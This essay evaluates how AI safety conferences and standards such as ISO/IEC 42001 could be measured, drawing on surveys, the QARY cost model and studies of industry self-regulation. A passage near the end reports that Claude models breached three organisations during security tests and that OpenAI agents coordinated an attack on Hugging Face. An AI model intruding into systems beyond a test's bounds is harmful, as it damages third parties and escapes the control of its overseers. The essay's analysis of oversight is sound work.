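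Of the conference's 105 in-person attendees, 68 answered a survey afterwards. (The organisers give the response rate as 58%, but 68 out of 105 is 65%.) The survey asked how satisfied people were, how hard the talks were to follow, whether they had learned something, and whether they had met a new research collaborator. All respondents said they had learned something, and 45% reported a new collaborator. Of the 15 speakers who replied, 13 thought the conference had been worth the effort and the time away from other work. The organisers concluded that they had certainly achieved their first three goals and that it was too early to judge the fourth.

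The attendee survey is weak evidence that the conference met two of its goals. Only about 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers, so most of the answers came from people the first goal wasn't about. A survey of people who chose to come also can't show what researchers elsewhere think of the organisers. The second goal has better support because even the speakers learned something, although the most cited researchers were much less likely to report a new collaborator.

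On the fourth goal, the organisers held another conference the next year, but that doesn't show that people came because they expected to meet everyone else. Even attendance can be uncertain. The second conference's event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025), gives a limit of 120 seats but lists 169 people as having gone, perhaps because some registered and didn't attend.

The organisers of the AI Safety Europe Retreat waited longer before asking about results. The retreat brought 67 people who worked on AI safety, or intended to, to Berlin for three days in 2023. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes two surveys. The form at the end of the retreat asked participants how many more people in AI safety they would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as half an hour's feedback on a draft. The average was 6.7. This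 is a better question than "did you make useful contacts?", because people are more likely to agree on what it means. Nine participants also mentioned projects they would start as a result of the retreat.

Four months later, 36 people (54%) replied to a second survey about the retreat's impact. Of these, 26 had made useful connections and seven had started research collaborations with people they met there. Five had applied to the training programme MATS because of the retreat; four got into its online course, and two went on to its research programme. One person had left a job to move into AI safety. Wache had guessed that about five of the nine planned projects would continue after the initial enthusiasm faded, but more than nine people had started one.

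These results are more convincing than Tokyo's because they are about actions. Wache also left out anything respondents said they would have done without the retreat, as a rough way to isolate its effect. But people can't easily tell what they would have done otherwise, especially if they were already planning to move into AI safety. People who benefited from the retreat may also have been more likely to reply. Among those who replied, 19% had started a collaboration. If none of the other 31 participants had, the figure for all participants would be 10%.

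The follow-up survey had a single open question, and Wache, who helped organise the retreat, sorted the answers into categories she calls subjective. This method could understate the retreat's influence as well as overstate it. She suspects that feeling part of a community matters more than the concrete results, and people are less likely to mention a feeling when asked about impact.

The Zurich AI Safety Day, on 27 September 2025, was a larger event meant partly to bring in new people. Zurich AI Safety and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, chose more than 200 participants from over 350 applicants. A feedback form was filled in by 85 people, or 34%. They rated the day 4.63 out of 5 and reported about five meaningful new connections each. Of those who answered, 80% had decided on concrete next steps, and 74% said that attending was at least three times as good as what they would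 otherwise have done with their time.

The last question is meant to measure the counterfactual, but respondents have to imagine spending the Saturday differently and estimate how much worse it would have been. The low response rate is a bigger problem. If the 85 respondents were 34% of those asked, the organisers asked about 250 people. The 80% with next steps are 68 people, which is only 27% of everyone asked if the people who didn't respond had no such plans. A next step could also be anything from reading a paper to leaving a job.

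The share of newcomers at the Zurich conference may be a more useful figure than participants' satisfaction. The organisers wanted 40% of participants to be new to AI safety and got 36.5%, so the conference did reach people outside the field. The organisers could write to the same newcomers a year later to find out whether they stayed in the field.

### A common unit for research

A funder has to compare a workshop with other uses of the same money, such as a researcher's salary, and satisfaction scores don't help with that. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs research and field-building programmes, published a model that measures the benefits of all these options in one unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as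 adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. A year of other kinds of work counts for more or less than one QARY.

For each participant in a programme, the Center adds up research over a career of up to 60 years:

**QARYs per participant = E × A × ∫ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × S(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60**

The letters stand for:

- **E**, how many hours of a scientist's work an hour of this person's work is worth
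- **A**, ability, where the average machine learning researcher is 1
- **L**, the amount of research the person does in a year, where full time is 1
- **R**, the relevance of the topic, where adversarial robustness is 1
- **P**, productivity compared with the person's peak
- **D**, a discount for research done later
- **S**, the probability that the person still works in AI

The benefit of a programme is the total for all participants with the programme, minus the total without it.

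The Center begins with a toy example in which a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 identical researchers. Every factor in the formula except relevance is 1. The programme raises the average relevance of their work to safety from 0 to 0.01, as if each researcher spent 1% of her time on adversarial robustness. Over 60 years, each participant produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so 100 participants produce 60. The programme therefore yields 600 QARYs per $1 million.

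So a barely noticeable change can look valuable when many people keep it up for a whole career. The Center's estimates for real programmes have the same structure, with more realistic numbers. Three were at NeurIPS: an evening social, the ML Safety Workshop, and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find harmful behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. For comparison, the Center estimated the benefit of paying a talented scientist for one year, or a talented doctoral student for five, to work on the same kind of hidden behaviour.

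| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funded scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funded doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

If these figures are right, a dollar spent on the social does about 170 times as much good as one spent on the scientist. The Center warned readers not to take the numbers out of context and said they should use the model to support their decisions, not to make them.

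### Where the numbers come from

The main reason for the gap is the cost per participant, which is about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. But how much participants did varied widely across these events. The Center counted as a participant anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes or saw at least one complete presentation at the workshop.

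The social's figure per $1 million is also somewhat artificial, because a million dollars would pay for about 190 such socials and there aren't 190 conferences like NeurIPS. The Center acknowledges that socials are much harder to expand than workshops or prizes.

The results also depend on the weights given to different kinds of researcher. A professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of one, although the student's expected weight rises to about 0.67 after graduation. Before applying these weights, the Center estimated 3,100 QARYs per $1 million for the workshop and 1,800 for the challenge. Afterwards the estimates were 6,500 and 690, because the workshop attracted many professors and the challenge attracted many engineers. Later adjustments produced the figures in the table. Most of the workshop's advantage over the challenge therefore comes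 from the weight given to professors. Professors do influence students and colleagues, but the weight of ten is a judgement, and a funder who preferred five would get a different result.

The Center also assumed that these events shift what participants study, but raise the average relevance of their later research by only about 0.05 to 0.1. In the prize challenge, for example, relevance rises from 5.05 to 5.15 for everyone except the engineers, whose relevance doesn't change. This could mean that everybody's research changes very slightly or that a few people change topic completely.

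The Center also counts research as worth 20% less for each year it is delayed, so work done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as work done today. It argues that early researchers have more influence over a new subfield because subfields tend to grow exponentially. Others think later research will be more valuable because researchers will have more advanced models to study. This disagreement matters a lot when comparing events for professionals with courses for students, who may not finish their doctorates for years, but little when comparing the three NeurIPS events. The discount, together with the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, lowered all three results about 14-fold and hardly changed their relative positions.

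### How small could the shift be?

The shift in topics is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt. The Center expected the workshop to have little effect on what people studied while preparing for it, so nearly all of its benefit comes from later research and is roughly proportional to the shift. If the shift is half as large as the Center thought, the workshop yields 1,650 QARYs per $1 million, and if it is a tenth as large, 330. The yield falls to the funded scientist's 170 only if the shift is about 19 times smaller than the Center thought.

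This margin is less comfortable when translated into people. At $200 per person, the workshop had about 550 participants, so an average shift of 0.1 adds up to 55 units of relevance. Someone who moves from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness contributes 10 units, so five or six such people would account for the whole effect, if all participants counted equally. The workshop would match the scientist's cost-effectiveness with one-nineteenth of that effect, or about 0.3 of a person. It is therefore more cost-effective than the scientist if roughly one workshop in three permanently changes a single participant's research in this way, and much more so if each workshop changes five people's.

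One convert among 550 people is plausible, but nobody knows whether the real number was five or zero. A feedback form could easily miss a convert or count somebody who was going to change topics anyway. The Center's conclusion may well be right, but the Center itself estimates that reasonable people could disagree about relevance by enough to change the results more than a thousandfold, far more than the factor of 19 between the workshop and the scientist.

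The comparison with the scientist also assumes that the scientist stops contributing when the funding ends, while workshop participants keep their slightly more relevant interests for years. A scientist who spends a paid year on AI safety might well continue, and is probably more likely to do so than someone who came to a workshop for one talk. On the other hand, the Center assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability, and a funder may not find such a person.

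### What readers objected to

One reader of the Center's code was surprised by how much value it assigned to the social. All of that value came from raising attendees' average research relevance from 0.206 to 0.257, an increase of about 25%, which seemed a lot for one evening. The reader calculated that this amounted to about half a year of high-quality safety research per attendee, and asked whether the Center knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had begun there. The code also seemed to use 400 attendees in one place and an average of about 312 in another, though an error of that size would matter much less than the size of the increase in relevance.

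Another reader asked how the Center had estimated the number of people who changed topics. One of the model's creators replied that the Center had asked people with direct experience of the events what they thought participants worked on before and after, and had then judged for itself how relevant each topic was. He called the process far from perfect and said the Center would like to survey participants before and after future events. He added that the ranking of the programmes didn't depend much on these guesses. The assumed effects on research differed by a factor of only about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the weight of the average participant by about seven.

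The reader objected that the ranking would change if workshops had changed 100 times as many people's research as socials did, and that the only reason to think they hadn't was that the same people had guessed similar numbers for both. The reader thought the model might help an organisation turn its own intuitions into decisions, but that outsiders learned little from it except what those intuitions were.

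The reader is right about the ranking. The reply shows only that the result is stable if the guesses are about right. But the model does show which quantity to measure, and the Center said how to measure it, by comparing participants' research records before and after the event with those of a control group. This would be more convincing than asking the organizers.

A QARY also measures only research. A civil servant who attends a workshop and later writes a good law adds nothing to the total, and neither does a better relationship between rival companies. Organisers who mainly want companies to cooperate would need another measure.

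### A randomised experiment at Harvard

Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of conferences, though mostly on collaboration rather than on changes of topic. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, tested whether meeting face to face makes scientists more likely to work together. They used a 2012 Harvard Medical School competition for up to $800,000 in medical imaging grants. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, which had 402 participants in total.

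Each evening the organisers randomly assigned people to one of four rooms, with 28 to 43 people in each. For 90 minutes, half the people in a room stood by posters describing their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everybody received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all four rooms, so a lack of contact information alone would not explain any tendency for people from the same room to apply together more often.

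Among pairs of scientists who attended on the same evening, 0.28% of those in the same room later applied for a grant together, 75% more than the 0.16% of those in different rooms. Both rates are low because almost all pairs of scientists at a large institution never work together. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have been expected to do so by chance, so 90 minutes of conversation produced roughly eight extra pairs.

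With so few pairs, the estimate is imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%, but in their main table the effect is significant only at the 10% level, which would normally mean that the interval includes zero. The result is therefore good evidence that meetings help scientists collaborate, but poor evidence of how much. Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as the others, and Boudreau and colleagues take no position on whether such events make science more productive.

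Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same scientists' publications for six years. Pairs who met and shared some interests later wrote 1.2 more papers together. Pairs from the same field wrote fewer together and cited each other much less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. This suggests seating interpretability researchers at an AI safety workshop next to people who study related problems with other methods, rather than next to each other. These results come from biomedical scientists and may not hold for machine learning researchers.

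Everyone in the Harvard experiment attended an event, so the experiment shows the value of being in the same room, not the value of attending. Its results also suggest caution about surveys. In Tokyo, 45% of respondents said they had met a new collaborator. At Harvard, the eight extra pairs could include at most 16 people, or 4% of participants. These figures aren't directly comparable, because having a promising conversation is different from applying for a grant together. But many of the collaborations people expect at the end of a conference probably never happen, or would have happened anyway.

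### A conference that a hurricane cancelled

The best evidence for the value of attending a conference at all comes from the cancellation of the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual meeting. The association cancelled it because of Hurricane Isaac, less than 48 hours before it was due to start in New Orleans on 30 August. The programme was already public, so researchers knew who would have been there. Campos, Leon and McQuillin used this in *Lost in the Storm* to estimate how many collaborations the cancellation prevented.

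The researchers couldn't just compare 2012 with earlier years, because something else might have changed in political science at the same time. They therefore used a second large conference as a comparison, the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, which had taken place as usual that April. Suppose that 10% of people at each conference normally write a paper with another participant, and that in 2012 the figure falls to 8% for the cancelled conference and 9.5% for the other. The drop at the second conference suggests that half a percentage point of the drop at the first would have happened anyway, so the cancellation accounts for the remaining 1.5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

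The data covered 17,467 academics listed in the programmes of the two conferences between 2009 and 2012. The cancellation made those due to attend 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. The loss was in collaborations between people at different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet. When pairs who were due to attend the cancelled meeting did publish together, their papers appeared in journals ranked an average of five places lower than those of pairs whose conference took place.

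*Lost in the storm*, a Times Higher Education article on a presentation of the research, reports that the academics should have produced 624 joint papers but published 548, 76 fewer. That is a fall of 12%, not 16%, which may reflect a different version of the analysis. Either way, the effect is real but moderate, since most of the joint papers appeared without the conference.

The cancelled meeting was also an important academic job market, and the hurricane stopped the interviews as well as the talks. Some collaborations may have been lost because people didn't get jobs at the same time or place, rather than because they missed each other's presentations. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because the programmes list every author on a paper, including some who never planned to travel. Counting them makes the conference look less influential than it was.

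*The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the same accident to measure the effect on individual papers. It compared 29,142 papers and found that presentation at the conference raised a paper's chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Organisers who want more people to notice safety research could reasonably hope for a similar effect, though machine learning papers usually reach their readers online before anyone presents them.

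None of this research shows that a conference can persuade somebody to change fields. The Harvard scientists had already volunteered to work on imaging, and the political scientists stayed in their own field. AI safety organisers can infer from these studies that meetings probably lead to some new collaborations, but not that a vision researcher who attends a safety workshop will start working on safety.

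### A lottery for borderline applicants

Popular AI safety events already turn people away, and organisers could use those people as a comparison group. More than 350 people applied for the Zurich AI Safety Day. *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, on an earlier event with 65 participants, reports that the organisers had to refuse several people for lack of space. Wache closed applications to the Berlin retreat early and thinks she would otherwise have had about 50 more qualified applicants.

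Simply comparing accepted and rejected applicants would be misleading, since organisers accept the people they consider most promising, who would probably have done better anyway. But organisers can rarely be confident that the last person they accepted was more promising than the first person they rejected, so they could draw lots among applicants near the cutoff. Campos and colleagues mention a precedent from economics, a randomised trial of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, which looked at participants' later publications and grants.

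Suppose 300 people apply for 150 places. The organisers could do the following:

1. Explain on the application form that a lottery will decide some of the places, and ask for permission to follow up with everyone.
2. Accept the 100 strongest applicants and reject the 100 who clearly don't fit. The other 100 enter the lottery for the remaining 50 places.
3. Before the draw, publish the main outcome and the date for checking it. A reasonable choice is whether, within a year, the person has submitted a paper on AI safety or started a job or training programme in it.
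4. Draw separately among students, professors and people from industry, so that one group doesn't get most of the professors by luck.
5. A year later, look up all 100 people in the same way, preferably without knowing who won.

The organisers have to choose which outcome to measure in advance. Otherwise they could check 20 outcomes and report the one that looked best, and even if the workshop had no effect, about one of the 20 would look statistically significant by chance. They should also keep winners who didn't attend in the winners' group, because people who drop out may be less committed, and leaving them out would make the workshop look better than it was.

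The test would take little extra work because the workshop is happening anyway. If checking one person's publications and current job takes half an hour, checking 100 people takes about 50 hours. Public records are also better than a survey, since people who lost the lottery have little reason to answer one.

The main weakness is the small number of people, 50 in each group. If 20% of the losers achieved the outcome, organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting the workshop's effect only if about 46% of the winners did. Few workshops are that effective. Four workshops of the same size could pool their results, which would put 200 people in each group and make it possible to detect a rise from 20% to about 32%. The organisers would have to agree beforehand to measure the same outcome at all four.

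Even then, a lottery couldn't detect the tiny shift that the Center for AI Safety assumed for its NeurIPS workshop. To detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of people working on safety, organisers would need about 8,000 people in each group. A lottery is better suited to a selective workshop, where organisers spend more on each person and hope for a bigger change. If a pooled trial of such workshops found no difference, an effect too small to detect could still be worth the money, but organisers would have less reason to claim that the workshops change many careers.

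Losing the draw might also lead some applicants to give up on AI safety, which would exaggerate the workshop's measured benefit. Organisers can reduce this risk by telling them that they were good enough to enter the draw and lost by chance. Some losers will also attend another workshop, which would make the first one look less useful than it is. The result would apply only to borderline applicants. A famous professor whom the organisers accept without a draw may gain less, because she already knows many people in the field, or much more, because she can direct her students towards AI safety.

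An organiser who doesn't want to refuse anyone by lottery could randomise who meets whom, as the Harvard experiment did. Many workshops already arrange conversations between participants, so this would add almost no cost. The organisers could list suitable pairs, arrange meetings for a random half of them, and count how many pairs in each half write something together over the next two years. This would show whether the meetings lead to collaboration, but not whether the workshop brings anyone into the field.

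Neither design can measure a change in what a whole field expects of its members. For example, when NeurIPS requires a checklist from every author, authors have to complete it whether or not they won a place at a workshop.

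## How is the influence of a standard measured?

A workshop can influence people directly, through what they hear and whom they meet, but a standard makes people safer only after several steps. Someone who cares about safety has to join the committee, the committee has to accept her wording, companies have to adopt the standard, their staff have to change what they do, and the change has to prevent some harm. If each step had a 50% chance of success, all five would succeed about 3% of the time.

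There is something to count at every step, and every count can mislead:

| Step | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Meetings attended, comments submitted, editorships held | An expert can attend every meeting and change nothing |
| Text | Requested changes that appear in the final standard | Other people may have asked for the same changes |
| Adoption | Valid certificates, and the products or sites they cover | A certificate may cover a small part of a company |
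| Conduct | Violations, outside test results, launches that staff delayed | Companies that were already careful may be the ones that adopt |
| Harm avoided | Injuries, data leaks and other incidents, compared with similar companies | Serious incidents are rare, and careful companies may report more of them |

The counts near the top are the easiest to make, but they are the least direct measures of safety. Even a citation in EU law, which gives companies a strong reason to adopt a standard, isn't evidence that any of them has become more careful.

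### Comparing drafts with comments

Suppose a research group asks for 40 changes to a draft. Somebody can estimate the group's influence by splitting its comments into separate requests and checking which ones appear in the next draft, preferably without knowing who made each request. If 20 appear, the group might claim a success rate of 50%. But some changes matter more than others. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so replacing one word can matter more than adding a page of explanation. If 12 of the 20 changes only tidied up the wording, and other organisations also asked for six of the remaining eight, only two are left that the group alone requested, and the editor may have been planning those anyway.

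This method misses any influence that came before the first draft. A company whose internal policy became the starting text has few changes to request, so it would appear to have no influence. The method also misses proposals that were blocked before anyone wrote them down, such as a numerical limit that a delegation persuaded a committee not to adopt.

NIST published successive drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework and the comments it received, so outsiders can try to match changes to comments. SC 42 and JTC 21 keep their working drafts and comment tables confidential, so outsiders can only compare the enquiry draft with the published standard and can't see who asked for a change. Safety organisations could publish their own comments, and standards bodies could release the tables once a standard is out, perhaps without individuals' names. Otherwise, outsiders mostly have to rely on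 an organisation's own claim that it shaped a standard.

### Counting certificates and countries

The worldwide number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is an obvious but imperfect measure of adoption. ISO compiles such totals by surveying the companies that issue certificates. According to Mesopartner, a consultancy, important certifiers from seven countries, including Japan, Britain and the United States, didn't take part in the survey for 2019. A total can therefore fall because a big certifier didn't reply, even if no company gave up its certificate. Mesopartner also reports that some certifiers used to count certificates when ISO had asked for sites, so a company with one certificate for 30 offices could count once or 30 times. ISO began asking for separate figures for certificates and sites in 2018.

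Even an accurate total would count very different certificates equally. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 covers four services: one that gives customers access to AI models, a business assistant, a document reader and a tool that turns speech into text. It adds one to a worldwide total, as would the certificate of a start-up with ten employees.

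The scrutiny behind certificates may also vary. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, in July 2025, after AWS and others had already received their certificates (ISO, 2025). Early auditors had to follow general rules for certifying management systems, but these weren't written specifically for AI.

NIST doesn't certify companies against its AI Risk Management Framework, so there is no register of users to count. A survey would have to ask companies whether they use it, and a company could answer yes if one lawyer had read the framework or if it had reorganised all its testing around it. Respondents may also be unrepresentative. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a general survey, not specific to AI, in which respondents gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards. The survey's 861 responses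 came mostly from smaller firms and European organisations. People who take standards seriously are also more likely to answer questions about them, so a survey of AI companies would probably overstate how many use NIST's framework.

Countries can look impressive in a similar way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. Researchers placed each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. One indicator is about standards, and it depends on five facts:

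- whether the country has published AI standards, which can be exact copies of international ones
- whether it takes an active part in SC 42
- whether it has a certification or testing scheme for AI
- whether it has published, revised or reviewed an AI standard since 2024
- whether it has a public plan for more

Sixteen of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers, as many as on any other indicator. But a government could do all five things without any company changing how it tests its models. A seat in SC 42 can also help a country twice, because it counts towards a separate indicator on international cooperation.

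The researchers don't claim to have measured effects. They call their subject "readiness", give no country an overall grade, and warn against treating the results as a ranking. Their other indicators also show that the one on standards reveals little. Only six countries reached the top two tiers for reporting AI incidents, and only five for controlling how companies deploy risky systems.

### The chemical industry's code

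Some older industries have had codes and standards long enough for researchers to check what happened to pollution and injuries. American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

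The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt the programme, which had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the codes governed companies' practices but set no limits on the results. One code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could achieve by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

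King and Lenox used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to test two theories in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Many economists expect companies to cheat on such a code unless somebody can punish them. Other scholars think that embarrassment, shared values and good advice can be enough to make companies comply. The programme was a fair test of the second theory, because the trade association held thousands of meetings a year at which the leading companies could press the others to improve and help them do so. People who want AI safety norms to spread through conferences hope that those meetings will have a similar influence.

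King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the reports that American factories have to file on their toxic emissions. They weighted each substance by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it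 slowed them down.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members sped up their cuts while members of Responsible Care continued at roughly their old pace. An evaluation that looked only at the industry total would have credited the programme with a large success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have led non-members to cut emissions faster by directing public attention towards them.

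Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more thoroughly and so looked dirtier than they were. The codes also dealt with accidents and workers' health, which the study didn't measure.

### Two standards with outside auditors

Companies that adopt ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, usually pay an outside auditor to certify them. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash asked whether certified facilities complied better with American air pollution law. Of the 3,709 facilities in their data, 151 were certified by December 2001. The average facility was breaking the rules for about 2.7 of the 24 months in 2000 and 2001, or 11.4% of the time.

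Certified facilities might have differed from the others even before certification. Potoski and Prakash therefore first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, using its size, past violations, number of inspections and other information. They then adjusted for that likelihood when comparing the facilities' compliance. They estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or almost two months over the two years, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a week to nearly three and a half months.

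The adjustment depends partly on an assumption that a facility's emissions affect its decision to get certified but don't otherwise affect its compliance. This is more plausible than it sounds, because American air pollution rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork rather than quantities. Potoski and Prakash also got similar results without the assumption. The study counted a facility certified in late 2001 as certified for the whole two years, including the months before it had the certificate. It also didn't measure certification's effect on emissions, and a facility can comply with the law without polluting less.

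The evidence on injuries is closer to what safety researchers want to know. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with American government data on injuries at individual workplaces. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*. BSI welcomed the results, but it sells certification and so has a commercial interest in them.

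Certified workplaces had fewer injuries to begin with, so comparing them with all other workplaces would have overstated the standard's effect. Viswanathan and her colleagues instead matched them with similar uncertified workplaces and compared the changes over time, using the same difference-in-differences method that economists applied to the cancelled political science conference.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20% overall, and by 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), also found that safety improved after certification among 211 manufacturers listed on American stock markets.

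Matching can't rule out every other cause. A new factory manager who worries about accidents might apply for a certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year, and replacing the machines might explain the entire drop. Still, a 20% drop is large enough to take seriously, and the standard regulates only procedures. The result therefore weakens the case for dismissing ISO/IEC 42001 because it sets no limit on harm.

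### Why the results differ

Outside audits are the most obvious explanation. A chemical company in Responsible Care assessed its own compliance, while a company that wanted an ISO 14001 certificate usually had to pass an outside audit, and then another each year. Potoski and Prakash think auditors discourage deliberate violations and the management system catches accidental ones, but they admit they have no direct evidence for this.

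Sanctions probably matter too. An auditor can't fine a company but can refuse it a certificate, which some companies value highly. One manager told Potoski and Prakash that the plant flew an ISO 14001 flag. Membership of Responsible Care also helped a company's image, but a company could keep its membership without doing much.

The programmes also attracted different companies. Dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, perhaps because they most needed its protection, while safer workplaces sought OHSAS 18001. Outsiders could therefore infer different things from membership in each programme, even before considering whether the programme had changed its members.

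A less discussed explanation is that an injured worker costs an employer money, so a company that learns how to prevent injuries has a reason to do so, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the company. If somebody used a frontier AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the harm would also fall on people other than the developer. In that respect AI safety looks more like pollution than workplace injuries, so the OHSAS result may be too optimistic a guide.

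Three programmes are too few to show which of these explanations is right, especially since the researchers measured different outcomes. A better comparison is between Responsible Care before and after its reforms. According to King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, the industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leadership, adding outside verification and creating a way to discipline companies that fell short. Later research by King, Lenox and a colleague found that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. This fits the theory that checks and penalties matter, but the industry changed several things at once, so nobody can say which helped.

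King and Lenox also describe a programme that seems to have worked. It was run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators. The association had few members, they hardly competed, and a government regulator backed it. Twice the association passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both understand what a company is doing and punish it. Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely.

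### What decoupling looks like

Responsible Care shows why a company might adopt a standard on paper without changing its practice. King and Lenox compare the programme to a smoke screen. Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once every company belongs to the same programme, the careless ones are harder to spot. Membership also offers some protection after an accident, because the company can say it followed accepted practice.

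At an AI company, decoupling might mean that the paperwork is in order, but staff write the impact assessment after managers have set the launch date, or copy the previous product's assessment and change the name. A risk committee might also meet every month without ever delaying anything.

Dates and decisions reveal more than the documents themselves. Suppose a company has completed 50 impact assessments. A researcher could check how many were finished before the launch decision, and how many led the company to add a safeguard, postpone a product or drop it. If none led to such a change, the assessments are probably ceremonial. All 50 products may have been safe from the start, but then the researcher would expect at least a few assessments to record a problem that someone had already fixed.

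### Certificates and the intrusions of 2026

We could not yet learn much from a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001. The standard came out in December 2023, so even the earliest certified companies have a short record. More importantly, King and Lenox could do their research only because American law makes factories report their emissions. They thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries, and that is currently true of AI. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain what journalists noticed or companies chose to disclose.

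People may instead judge a standard's influence by a few famous incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another test, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). If these developers held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, critics could reasonably ask what the certificates were worth.

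There is some evidence that Anthropic did. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unsigned guide, dates its certificate to January 2025. The guide also calls this the first such certificate, although AWS had announced one two months earlier, so it isn't a very reliable source. Even if the date is right, the certificate may not have covered internal security tests. AWS's certificate covers four commercial services. Customers are the main people asking for certificates, so other companies also have more reason to certify the products they sell than their experiments on unreleased models. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a valid certificate in July and whether that certificate covered the test.

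If a certificate covered only a company's products, the intrusions wouldn't be evidence of how well the standard works, but they would show that customers shouldn't mistake the certificate for a judgement on the whole company. If it did cover the tests, the auditor's records might show that the company had no rule for isolating a test from the internet, that staff ignored the rule, or that they followed a rule that wasn't good enough. Only ignoring the rule would be decoupling. The other two findings would point to a weak audit or a weak standard.

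No single incident can show whether certification lowers the risk of an intrusion. Suppose certification halves a developer's chance of an intrusion, from 20% a year to 10%. Ten certified developers would still have about one intrusion a year between them, and each would look like proof that certification doesn't work. Disclosure makes the effect even harder to measure, because a company that searches thoroughly for its own failures and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. King and Lenox had the same concern about chemical companies that reported their emissions carefully.

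### A study that could detect an effect

The best model for a study of ISO/IEC 42001 is the work on OHSAS 18001. Researchers would compare companies before and after certification with similar companies that stayed uncertified. The hardest part is choosing an outcome. Suppose 10% of uncertified companies have a serious AI incident each year, and certification reduces this by a fifth, to 8%. Researchers would need about 3,200 companies in each group, all reporting their incidents honestly, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year of data.

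Outside tests would be more practical. Researchers could buy ordinary access to several hundred companies' chatbots and run the same kinds of tests every six months, such as attempts to extract other customers' data. They could see whether a company has a certificate without its permission, but they shouldn't know which companies have one when they score the results. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the changes in companies' scores over the period typically vary by about 15 points, around 140 companies in each group would be enough to detect an average gain of five points.

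Testing everyone on a fixed schedule also gives researchers a baseline from before companies start preparing for an audit. Companies often improve during that preparation, so a test just before certification would already include some of the benefit and make certification look less effective. Researchers can also check whether the companies that later got certified were improving at the same rate as the others beforehand. If they were already pulling ahead years earlier, certification probably isn't the reason for their lead.

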